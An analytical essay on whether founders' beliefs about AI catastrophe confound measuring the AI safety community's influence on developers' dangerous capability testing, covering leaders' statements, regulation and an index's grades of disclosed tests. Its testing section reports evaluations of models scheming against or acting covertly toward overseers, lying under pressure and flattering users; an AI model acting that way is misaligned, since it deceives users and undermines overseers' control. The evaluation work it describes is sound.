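# Founder beliefs as a confounder in measuring the AI safety community's influence on dangerous capability testing

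## Why would a founder's beliefs distort a comparison between AI developers?

Some companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for the ability to cause very serious harm. Others test little, or publish little about it. The companies that test most also tend to have close links with the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders, non-profits and forums that work to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from AI (an existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). It is natural to infer that the community caused the testing, and that the difference in testing between well-connected and poorly connected developers measures the size of its effect.

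The inference may be right, but it assumes that the two groups of companies would have behaved alike without the links. That is doubtful because the people who control these companies have their own views about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and those views could determine both whom they associate with and what they test.

### Tests, frameworks and ties

Dangerous capability tests check whether a model could help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, speed up AI research without human direction, or escape human control. A biology test might ask the model laboratory troubleshooting questions and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. A cyber test might give it a simulated network and score how far it breaks in. The results can change what a company does. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic,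 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon.

Two companies can both test for dangerous capabilities but differ greatly in how hard they try. Much depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best, for instance by giving it tools, more computing time, several attempts or extra training on the task. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what a would-be attacker could manage, according to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that is itself part of the safety community. Counting which companies run tests therefore misses much of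 the effort that a sceptical founder could cut back on.

Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with one by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that most risk management was still voluntary. A framework describes what a developer intends to do, so the number of frameworks is a poor guide to how many tests developers run.

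A tie is a link between a developer and the AI safety community. Ties come in several kinds:

- A founder: Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference of the non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2010, the year he co-founded DeepMind.
- A funder: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.
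- An adviser: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023.
- An employee: Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit.
- An evaluator: that centre's testing team, which later became the independent non-profit METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023.

Outside evaluators are very nearly part of the testing, so if they count as ties, the finding that developers with ties test more is nearly circular. This is less of a problem with funders and advisers.

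A weak-tie developer has few or no links to the AI safety community. The usual examples are Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. xAI is harder to classify because of its well-known adviser.

### Why weak-tie developers look like a control group

Whether ties to the safety community caused a company's testing depends on what the same company would have done without them, which nobody can observe. There is no Anthropic without these ties, and it isn't clear that a company founded without them would be recognisably Anthropic. Researchers therefore have to use other companies as a comparison.

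A natural experiment, in which chance or an outside rule decides who receives a treatment, sometimes provides a good comparison group. The United States chose conscripts for the Vietnam War by drawing birthdays in a lottery. Before the draft, men with unlucky birthdays were, on average, like men with lucky ones, so economists could reasonably attribute a later gap in their earnings to the draft.

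Developers with weak ties to the AI safety community resemble the untreated group in an experiment. They use broadly similar methods to train broadly similar models as developers with strong ties, and they compete for some of the same customers, but few people from the safety community have worked for them. If they test less for dangerous capabilities, the difference could be mistaken for the community's effect.

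Even a sound comparison would show only how ties to the community affect one developer in a world where the community already exists. Engineers at developers with weak ties can still read other companies' frameworks and run publicly available tests without meeting the people who wrote them. To the extent that they do, the community influences these developers too, and the gap between developers with strong and weak ties would understate its influence. Founders' beliefs would mostly have the opposite effect, making the gap overstate that influence.

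### Nobody assigned the ties

Developers choose their own ties to the AI safety community, as Anthropic did with its investors, instead of being assigned them at random. Because of this self-selection, developers with ties differ from those without before the ties have any effect. The relevant difference here is founder belief, which is what the people who control a developer think about whether advanced AI could cause catastrophe. The term includes chief executives who hold power similar to a founder's. Stated belief is what these people say in public, which may differ from what they think.

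Founders who think existential risk from AI is nonsense have little reason to hire people who spend their careers on it, take money from funders who want to prevent it, or pay for weeks of tests on whether a model could escape its operators' control. Their companies would have few ties to the safety community and run few of these tests, probably even if every safety organisation had offered its help for free.

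Suppose five of ten developers have worried founders with ties to the AI safety community, and four of those five test thoroughly. The other five have dismissive founders without ties, and one of them tests thoroughly. Suppose also that ties have no effect on testing. A comparison would still find thorough testing at 80% of the developers with ties and 20% of those without, and a careless reader would credit the community with the difference of 60 percentage points. All of that difference would be selection bias, the part of an observed difference between groups that would exist even if the treatment did nothing. Studying these ten developers more closely wouldn't help much, because no two of them have founders with the same belief and different ties.

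A founder who dismisses the idea of runaway AI may still worry about cyberattacks, because they are a familiar kind of disaster. If founders' beliefs explain the gap in testing between developers, the gap should be widest for tests of loss of control and narrower for cyber tests. But the safety community also tends to worry more about loss of control, so finding this pattern would do little to show whether the gap came from the founders' beliefs or the community's influence.

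### Four arrangements behind one correlation

In the invented example, founder belief is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other. This is one of at least four causal arrangements that would produce the same correlation between ties and testing. In the notation below, an arrow means "causes".

- Ties → testing. An adviser presses for a biology test, or an evaluator offers to run one, and the company does something it would otherwise have skipped.
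- Ties ← founder belief → testing. Worried founders seek out the community and also test. Dismissive founders do neither.
- Community → founder belief → testing, with founder belief → ties as well. The founder read the community's arguments years before starting the company and came away worried. Belief is then a mediator, a step on the path by which a cause has its effect.
- Testing → ties, or business interest → stated belief, with testing and ties following from the same interest. A company starts testing because large customers ask for it, then hires from the small pool of people who know how. Or its leaders talk about risk, or scoff at it, according to what suits the business. This is reverse causation: the supposed effect produces the supposed cause.

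The confounder and the mediator are the easiest to confuse because in both cases founder belief comes immediately before testing, and the gap shrinks if a researcher compares only developers whose founders are equally worried. This adjustment is correct if the belief came from outside the community, but if the community produced the belief, it removes the effect the researcher set out to measure. Researchers need biographical evidence about the founders to tell which happened, because testing data can't distinguish the two cases.

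Other pairs call for other evidence.

| Rival explanations | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Ties cause testing / founder belief causes both | Ties change while the same founder stays in charge with the same views. Testing should follow only if ties matter. |
| Ties cause testing / the community works through founder belief | A dismissive founder acquires ties anyway, say through an investor, and stays dismissive. Testing should rise only if ties work without persuading the founder. |
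| Ties cause testing / testing or business interest comes first | The dates of the first serious tests, the first ties and the first commercial demand for testing. |
| Founder belief causes both / the community shaped that belief | The founder's views before any contact with the community. |
| Founder belief causes both / testing or business interest comes first | What the founder said before there was anything to gain by it, and whether words and tests shift when the commercial interest shifts. |
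| The community shaped founder belief / testing or business interest comes first | Whether the founder's worry began with the community's arguments, or only after the company's own test results or a change in its market. |

These observations are hard to find because ties seldom change without a change in beliefs. When an adviser or a safety team leaves a company, it is often because the company's leaders have changed their minds. Dates can also mislead, since a company that plans to start testing may hire for it first, which makes the tie look like the cause of a decision that was made earlier.

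These arrangements can also occur together. A worried founder may bring in an evaluator, who then proposes tests the founder would never have thought of. The founder's beliefs explain why the tie exists, but the tie still influences the testing. For most developers, the sensible question is probably how much each path contributes.

Model capability and funding could also be common causes, alongside founder belief. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which outside graders tend to rank above other developers on dangerous capability testing, also build some of the most capable models. A company with much less capable models has fewer dangerous capabilities to find, and often less money to spend on testing.

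### Laws that apply whatever a founder thinks

Several jurisdictions now require some testing or disclosure. The European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025, and following a voluntary Code of Practice is one recognised way to comply. The European Commission's power to fine these providers up to 3% of global turnover starts on 2 August 2026, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. It has applied since 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly identical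 duties, which take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The state laws may not last. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September on a draft federal bill that would override them.

They also leave a founder a lot of discretion. Under the statute in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The statute doesn't prescribe a particular test, and it seems to allow a developer to report that it used no outside evaluators. It counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million and it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

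The European code is more demanding. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. But signing is voluntary, so a founder's beliefs could drive the decision. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed, though the Act binds providers of the most advanced models in the EU market whether they sign or not. IBM and the French developer Mistral AI did sign, and neither is known for close links with the safety community, so ties to that community don't fully explain who signed.

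What companies did before August 2025 was mostly voluntary. A framework that a weak-tie developer publishes after that may reflect legal requirements more than its founder's beliefs, so a narrowing gap between developers is no longer evidence that ties never mattered. The laws could also hide the community's influence. If its members helped bring about the laws, they would have raised testing even at companies that wanted nothing to do with the community, and a comparison between developers with and without ties would miss that effect because it reached both groups.

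## What do AI company leaders say about existential risk, and do their words show what they believe?

To check whether founder belief explains the gap in testing, researchers first have to measure that belief, and for most founders the only evidence is what they say they believe. Leaders of the largest developers have said a lot about human extinction to senators, podcast hosts and, in Elon Musk's case, a jury.

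### What leaders have said

The fullest collection of leaders' statements on existential risk is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers up to 3 June 2026. One of its 37 indicators grades companies on whether their leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe, and on how often, specifically and prominently they do so. The institute exists to reduce these risks, and its grading scale marks down companies whose messaging plays them down. The quotations are therefore more useful than the grades for measuring belief, since a leader who had studied the question carefully and concluded that the danger was small would score badly.

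A simpler measure is who signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The institute lists signatories at four of its nine developers:

- Anthropic: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, and co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah.
- OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and board member Adam D'Angelo.
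- Google DeepMind: chief executive Demis Hassabis, co-founder Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim.
- xAI: co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, but not Musk.

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk lists nobody at Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai (a Chinese developer) or Alibaba Cloud. Signing required little of the signatories, and they may have changed their minds since. A signature also may not reflect the view of the person who runs the company. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed, but two weeks later its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED that he wasn't worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that rivals people at nearly everything.

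The table gives one or two characteristic positions for each leader, including three at large technology companies outside the index.

| Developer | Leader | Stance | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25% | 2026 |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence; later, living through its arrival will feel "impressive but manageable" | 2015; 2025 |
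| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | AI's risks are as serious as climate change, and the world can't afford the same delay | 2023 |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | "The biggest risk could be missing out" | 2025 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Deception by AI is one of the "longer-term theoretical risks"; an untrustworthy government or company with the strongest AI is a bigger worry | 2024 |
| xAI | Elon Musk | AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat"; later, a 10% to 20% chance that it "goes bad" | 2014; 2024 |
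| Mistral | Arthur Mensch | Warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics" | 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | No known public position | – |
| Z.ai | Zhang Peng | Signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Several | Leaders rarely discuss the subject | To 2026 |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | "Not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" | 2023 |
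| Amazon | Jeff Bezos | The idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" | 2018 |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Has never worried about the technology | 2023 |

Some leaders have taken firmer positions since the spring of 2026. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing work on the most advanced models. Hassabis had already said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that this support was heavily conditional, since several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and that nobody offered to go first. In September, Amodei urged developers to improve their models more slowly. Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) reports that by 1 December OpenAI was calling for limits on how powerful superintelligence (AI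 far more capable than any human) can become, and Anthropic wanted development to keep pace with safety measures.

### What the dismissive leaders dismiss

The institute's reviewers judged Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies. Mensch, Zuckerberg and Huang disagree with the worried founders about different things, and their reasons have different implications for testing, so they don't fit in a single "dismissive" category.

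Huang comes closest to saying that AI can't cause a catastrophe. He told The New Yorker in 2023 that he knew how the technology worked, that it only processed data, and that it was no different from a microwave oven. Someone who believes this has no reason to test for loss of control. Yet in the same profile Huang insisted that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, which doesn't fit the microwave comparison.

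Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, sounded just as categorical in 2024 when he called fears of extinction "complete B.S." He argued that before worrying about superintelligence, people should have "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat, according to the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. LeCun has long maintained that language models lack abilities a cat has, such as a working picture of the physical world and the ability to plan, and that more training of the same kind won't supply them. If he is right, dangerous AI needs a new design, and engineers can make that design safe as they develop it.

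His argument is serious when applied to AI that outwits its makers, but it is much less reassuring about misuse. Anthropic's Mythos model presumably lacks a cat's understanding of the physical world, yet by April 2026 it had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks on them.

LeCun also didn't control Meta. Zuckerberg does, and his position has changed. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". By April 2024 he was saying only that nothing developers would build in the next year came close to posing an existential risk, and he thought the people who worried about bioweapons had a point. A founder with the 2016 view probably wouldn't start testing for loss of control as models improved, but one with the 2024 view could do so without changing his mind.

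Mensch has given the most reasons, starting with an early 2024 conversation with the investor Elad Gil, *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*. He complained that people were merging very different debates. He called existential risk "ill defined", with little scientific evidence behind it, and saw no good evidence that language models helped anyone make bioweapons. He wanted developers to focus on controlling what deployed models say, handling their biases and evaluating products properly. He said he had spoken up because of a movement against open-source AI in late 2023, and that openness was the right way to make the technology secure.

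This position was reasonable at the time. "Existential risk" covers scenarios that have little in common, and in early 2024 the published evidence on bioweapons was limited. The bioweapons part of the argument is much weaker now, because by 2025 three leading developers couldn't rule out AI help with bioweapons based on their own tests.

Mensch also doubts the premise of most loss-of-control scenarios. Fortune (2024) reported his view that the industry's fascination with AGI was "very religious", and he has said, perhaps partly as a joke, that as a strong atheist he doesn't believe in AGI. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he was still playing down apocalyptic risks on French radio while promoting a new model that could run for hours.

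At other times he has argued that present harms matter more. In The Bridge Chronicle's *Mistral AI CEO Sounds Alarm*, he names people becoming lazy as the greatest danger, and in February 2026 he told Le Monde that the greatest danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote. Someone with these priorities might skip biology tests but has good reason to test for manipulation, which signatories of the European code must do.

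His best-known claim is that the warnings are a pretext. Franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he accused American competitors of fear marketing and said the regulation they wanted would cement monopolies. He could be right about their motives even if the danger is real. The evidence for his accusation is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for regulation, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Companies that wanted regulation to protect them from competitors would have had little reason to oppose it. California's later law, SB 53, applies its heavier duties only to large developers, so many potential competitors are exempt from them.

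In September 2026 Mensch described the American safety debate as "a cover for the negligence" of some rivals. But he also said that AI agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He added that Mistral gives its business customers tools for monitoring their agents. *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (International Business Times, 2026) also reports that he called for containment and monitoring. Labelling him "dismissive" would miss that he was talking about controlling AI systems, though on a small scale.

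### Four hard cases

Musk's stated beliefs are the hardest to take at face value. He has warned of extinction since 2014, told senators in 2023 that there was a chance "above zero" that AI would kill everyone, and repeated the warning to jurors in 2026 at the trial of his lawsuit against Altman. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told the writer Yascha Mounk that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began with the idea of being safer, and that Musk too had professed terror of existential risk before he started xAI. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI a failing grade and ranked it seventh of nine, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

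Musk's warnings about AI may be insincere, but that is not an obvious explanation, because he began making them nine years before he founded xAI and supported SB 1047 when most of the industry opposed it. He may instead believe that AI is dangerous but doubt that testing is the remedy. When he launched xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI built to understand the universe would want to keep humans around because they are interesting. On that theory, safety depends on giving the model the right curiosity, and measuring whether it can help with a cyberattack is a side issue. Founders have a reason to test only if they believe both that AI could cause a catastrophe and that testing would make one less likely, and most public statements are evidence only of the first belief.

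Altman's record is hard to interpret because his statements have changed so much. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us", signed the extinction statement and asked the Senate for federal licensing of AI. That November he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. In May 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", and his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* that year was largely optimistic. In November 2025 OpenAI again described the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic, and in June 2026 Altman co-wrote the plan in which the company endorsed the option of a pause.

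He may have updated his views in both directions as the technology developed, or he may adjust what he says to suit OpenAI's interests or the politics of the day. He gave both the 2023 and 2025 testimony to Congress, so a different kind of audience doesn't explain that reversal. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who uses the 2015 quotation to explain OpenAI's testing in 2025 will classify him differently from one who uses the blog post. The safest choice is a statement he made shortly before the decision about testing, though even that may not reflect what he believed.

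At Google, it isn't obvious whose belief counts. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, regularly talks about extreme risks. He has called deception by AI "incredibly dangerous" and said it is unclear how controllable superintelligence will be. Pichai runs the parent company and would presumably make the final decision if they disagreed. In April 2023 he told *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it, but by 2026 the risks he named in public were mainly a digital divide and changes to the workforce.

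Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold most of the voting power. In private, Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "speciesist", which neither expresses worry about the risk nor denies it. Researchers could defensibly code Google DeepMind as worried or unworried depending on whose beliefs they count, so they should decide that before looking at the testing data.

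DeepSeek has produced almost no statements to code. Liang rarely speaks in public, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told the company not to engage with the media without approval. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a state-backed conference in late 2025 that AI's effect on society could be "dangerous", but he was talking largely about jobs, and he doesn't run the company. Liang's silence is compatible with any belief about existential risk. Running a Chinese company doesn't fully explain that silence, because Zhang Peng signed the call to prohibit superintelligence as chief executive of Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Zhang's case raises the same problem as Musk's, in a milder form. He signed one of the strongest statements any of these leaders has endorsed, but Z.ai still has no published frontier safety framework.

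The Future of Life Institute found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation, and that this makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its reviewers contrasted Hassabis's public concern with Google's unhelpfulness on policy. They criticised OpenAI for its shifting positions on state laws and its connection to Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped to found and that opposes regulation it considers burdensome. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund any such group. The reviewers also saw a gap between what Musk says and what xAI says and does.

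Much of this evidence concerns lobbying, and a leader can sincerely fear AI and still think a particular bill is bad, so the finding is weaker evidence about belief than it first appears. It also doesn't show that leaders' statements are worthless, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind still rank second and third in the index. The institute noticed something similar at Anthropic, which isn't one of the three companies. Amodei's warnings grew sharper in early 2026, while the company replaced binding promises about its own conduct, including on pausing, with recommendations for the whole industry.

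### How a bad measure of belief distorts the comparison

Leaders' statements can misrepresent their beliefs at random, as when a journalist picks an unrepresentative quotation, a leader speaks loosely on a podcast, or a researcher misreads an ambiguous answer. These errors don't cancel out when a study is trying to control for belief as a confounder.

Suppose there are 100 developers, half with worried founders and half with dismissive ones. Of the worried founders, 80% have ties to the safety community and 80% test thoroughly. Of the dismissive founders, 20% have ties and 20% test thoroughly. Ties have no effect, so founders with the same belief test equally often whether or not they have ties. Even so, 68% of the developers with ties test thoroughly, compared with 32% of those without, and this gap of 36 percentage points comes entirely from belief. A researcher who knew what each founder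 really believed could compare founders with the same belief and would find no gap.

Now suppose the researcher has only public statements, and one founder in five, at random, says the opposite of what they believe. Among founders who sound worried, 76% of those with ties test thoroughly, against 50% of those without. Among founders who sound dismissive, the figures are 50% and 24%. The gap is still about 26 points in each group. Adjusting for these statements removes only about a quarter of the bias, and the researcher would mistake the rest for the community's influence.

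The same errors make belief look less important than it is. The gap in testing rates between worried and dismissive founders is 60 percentage points when founders are grouped by what they believe, but only 36 when they are grouped by what they say. Random error therefore makes the community look more influential relative to belief, both by understating belief's effect and by attributing part of that effect to community ties.

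Strategic speech is harder to deal with because it can bias the result in either direction. Leaders sometimes have reasons to sound calm. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world. Leaders can also have reasons to sound alarmed, such as recruiting researchers who care about safety or, if Mensch is right, winning rules that hold back competitors. Whether such interests also change what leaders believe is a separate question.

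What matters for the comparison is whether the shading goes along with ties. Suppose that leaders with ties exaggerate their worry by *g* points on a ten-point scale, while leaders without ties speak honestly. Each point of real worry raises a company's testing score by *b*, and ties raise it by *t*. A study that adjusts for stated belief will then estimate the effect of ties as

*t* − (*b* × *g*)

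because it mistakes the exaggeration for real worry and expects it to have produced testing. If ties add 12 points to the testing score, each point of worry adds 3, and leaders with ties exaggerate by 4 points, the estimate is 12 − (3 × 4) = 0. A real effect of the community has disappeared. If leaders without ties are the ones who exaggerate, perhaps to make up for a thin safety record, *g* is negative and the community looks more effective than it is. If everyone shades their words by the same amount, the comparison between companies survives, though a comparison of the same leader over time may not.

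Older statements were probably less influenced by commercial motives, but they add more random error. Musk's statements in 2014, Altman's in early 2015 and Zuckerberg's in 2016 came before their companies had advanced chatbots to sell, but they are many years old and the three may have changed their minds since. There is no early statement from Liang, so a careful study would run its analysis twice, once counting him as worried and once as dismissive. With only nine developers, the two analyses could easily give different results.

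## Do developers with dismissive leaders test less for dangerous capabilities?

Developers with dismissive leaders disclose less testing on average, but the size of the difference depends on how a researcher classifies one or two leaders. By June 2026, the three developers that had disclosed the most testing all had leaders who had voiced concern about catastrophe, but so did Z.ai, which had disclosed almost none.

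### How the index grades testing

The best evidence comes from the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, because it applies the same questions to nine developers. Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from research papers, news reports, a survey of the companies, and system cards, which describe a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. Seven outside researchers then gave the companies letter grades in six domains covering 37 indicators. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged the grades.

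The relevant domain, risk assessment, has six indicators. Three concern the developer's own work: which dangerous capabilities it tests for, how it tries to draw them out, and whether it runs controlled trials of whether the model helps people do harmful tasks better. The other three concern outsiders: whether independent experts review the developer's tests, whether outsiders test the model before release, and whether the developer rewards people who find flaws in its safeguards. A grade of C means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment.

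The overall grade would be a poor measure for studying founder belief. Developers earn it partly for having leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk, so it would correlate with stated belief even if belief had no effect on testing.

### What each developer had disclosed by June

In the table below, "none" means the institute found no disclosed test. Misalignment tests look for signs that a model deceives people or pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

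| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Two benchmarks | None | Honesty and sycophancy only | D- |
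| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One benchmark score, unrelated to risk | None | None | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | None | None | None | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None | None | None | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None | None | None | None | F |

Developers that get a "yes" for dangerous capability testing can have done very different amounts of work. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and chemistry by having eleven experts probe it for dangerous help and by giving it long virology tasks with specialist tools. Anthropic decided that the model needed its stronger safeguards, although the model fell short of the threshold for helping with novel weapons. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with human specialists. One of its tests asks three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols, and an expert at the 80th percentile scores only 36.4%. Google DeepMind drew on early results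 from a laboratory trial in which novices had help from AI models, including an older Gemini. xAI relied on existing question sets about subjects such as failed experiments and genetic cloning, and it didn't assign its model a risk level.

Anthropic and xAI both ran Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that was one of only two cyber tests xAI disclosed. Opus 4.7 solved an average of 96% of Anthropic's chosen puzzles on the first attempt, and Anthropic acknowledged that recent models were close to the top score on tests of this kind. Anthropic also measured whether the model could turn browser crashes into working attacks, and the UK's AI Security Institute tried an early version on a simulated corporate network. Timing explains part of the contrast, since xAI's system card was several months older. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated networks and had it look for flaws in heavily defended real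 software. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached its early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the threshold itself.

None of the five lowest-graded developers disclosed a test of whether its model could speed up AI research. OpenAI built tests from 41 bugs in its own experiments and 20 problems that had each taken senior staff at least a day. Google DeepMind used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research problems that take human engineers several hours each. Anthropic relied partly on the judgement of the officer in charge of its safety framework, who concluded that Opus 4.7 was not close to replacing its senior researchers. The officer may be right, but outsiders can't repeat that judgement as they could a benchmark.

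To test for misalignment, the three leading developers checked whether their models could act covertly or scheme against their overseers. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than earlier models but found nothing severe. xAI measured whether Grok 4.1 would lie under pressure or flatter users, and the model did worse than its predecessor on both.

None of the nine developers ran a controlled trial of human misuse with the model the reviewers graded, and none had independent experts check that model's safety tests.

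Something besides founder belief must affect what xAI and Mistral test or publish, because their missing tests don't match what their founders dismiss. Musk warns mostly about AI that takes over or kills everyone, yet xAI disclosed least about tests of AI research and misalignment. Mensch has called AI's influence on how people think and vote the greatest danger, but the institute found no disclosed manipulation tests for Mistral Large 3 (or for GPT-5.5).

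The table may rate Alibaba Cloud slightly too harshly. In a separate domain on current harms, the reviewers praised the company's openness about misaligned behaviour in its models.

### xAI's newer system cards

xAI's grade partly reflects old evidence. The institute used xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, although xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) had come out eight weeks before the deadline. The company now trades as SpaceXAI. It released Grok 4.5 in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and Grok 4.6 in August.

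SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes much more testing. With its usual safeguards off, the model reproduced 79.7% of the known software flaws in a benchmark called CyberGym, close to the scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It answered 67.4% of the questions in a virology troubleshooting test. SpaceXAI concluded that the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry was below the danger thresholds in its framework. The company also gave an unrestricted version to unnamed outside cyber evaluators and says they confirmed its results.

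LatchBio, an outside company, tested Grok 4.6 on biology tasks. According to SpaceXAI, the model refused 59.2% of the tasks designed to probe for misuse and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. These figures mainly show whether the safeguards stop the right requests, so they are weak evidence about what the model could do without safeguards.

One of the index's reviewers had complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including the lack of data on AI research. The August card has a section on AI research. In one experiment, SpaceXAI asked an earlier version of Grok 4.6 to speed up its own responses. In five hours the model worked through 297 possible changes and submitted seven, three of which now run in the company's chat service. The gains were small, at 1.5% for one stage of processing and 3.1% for another.

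SpaceXAI presents this as a strength of the product. In the card, it sets no level of AI research ability that would call for extra precautions, and it predicts that progress here will improve the model's other skills. A worried company might run almost the same experiment to find out whether humans were losing control of AI development. A founder can therefore have a capability measured without fearing it, and a simple count of tests would not distinguish the two companies. On misalignment, the card still covers only honesty and sycophancy.

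The timing of xAI's framework also makes Musk's beliefs a doubtful explanation for the improvement. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which refers to "comprehensive evaluations measuring dual-use capabilities", is dated 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53, which requires such frameworks, took effect. xAI had an earlier framework, so the law can't fully explain the improvement.

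Other developers, including Mistral, have also released models since June, so regrading only xAI would bias the comparison in its favour. The calculations below therefore use the June grades for all nine developers.

### Setting stance against grades

On the index's scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 points, a D+ 1.3, a D- 0.7 and an F nothing. Five developers have leaders who have voiced concern about catastrophe: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai. Their average for risk assessment is

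(2.3 + 2.3 + 2.3 + 0.7 + 0) ÷ 5 = 1.52

Meta and Mistral, whose leaders have played down the danger, score 0.65 on average. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, whose leaders have said little or nothing about it, both score 0.

Developers with dismissive leaders do have lower grades on average. But grades in the concerned group range from 0 to 2.3, the same range as all nine companies, so a leader's voiced concern is a poor guide to how much the company tests. The absence of voiced concern is more informative, since no developer outside the concerned group did better than a D+. On this coding, having a concerned leader looks close to necessary for a good grade but is clearly not sufficient.

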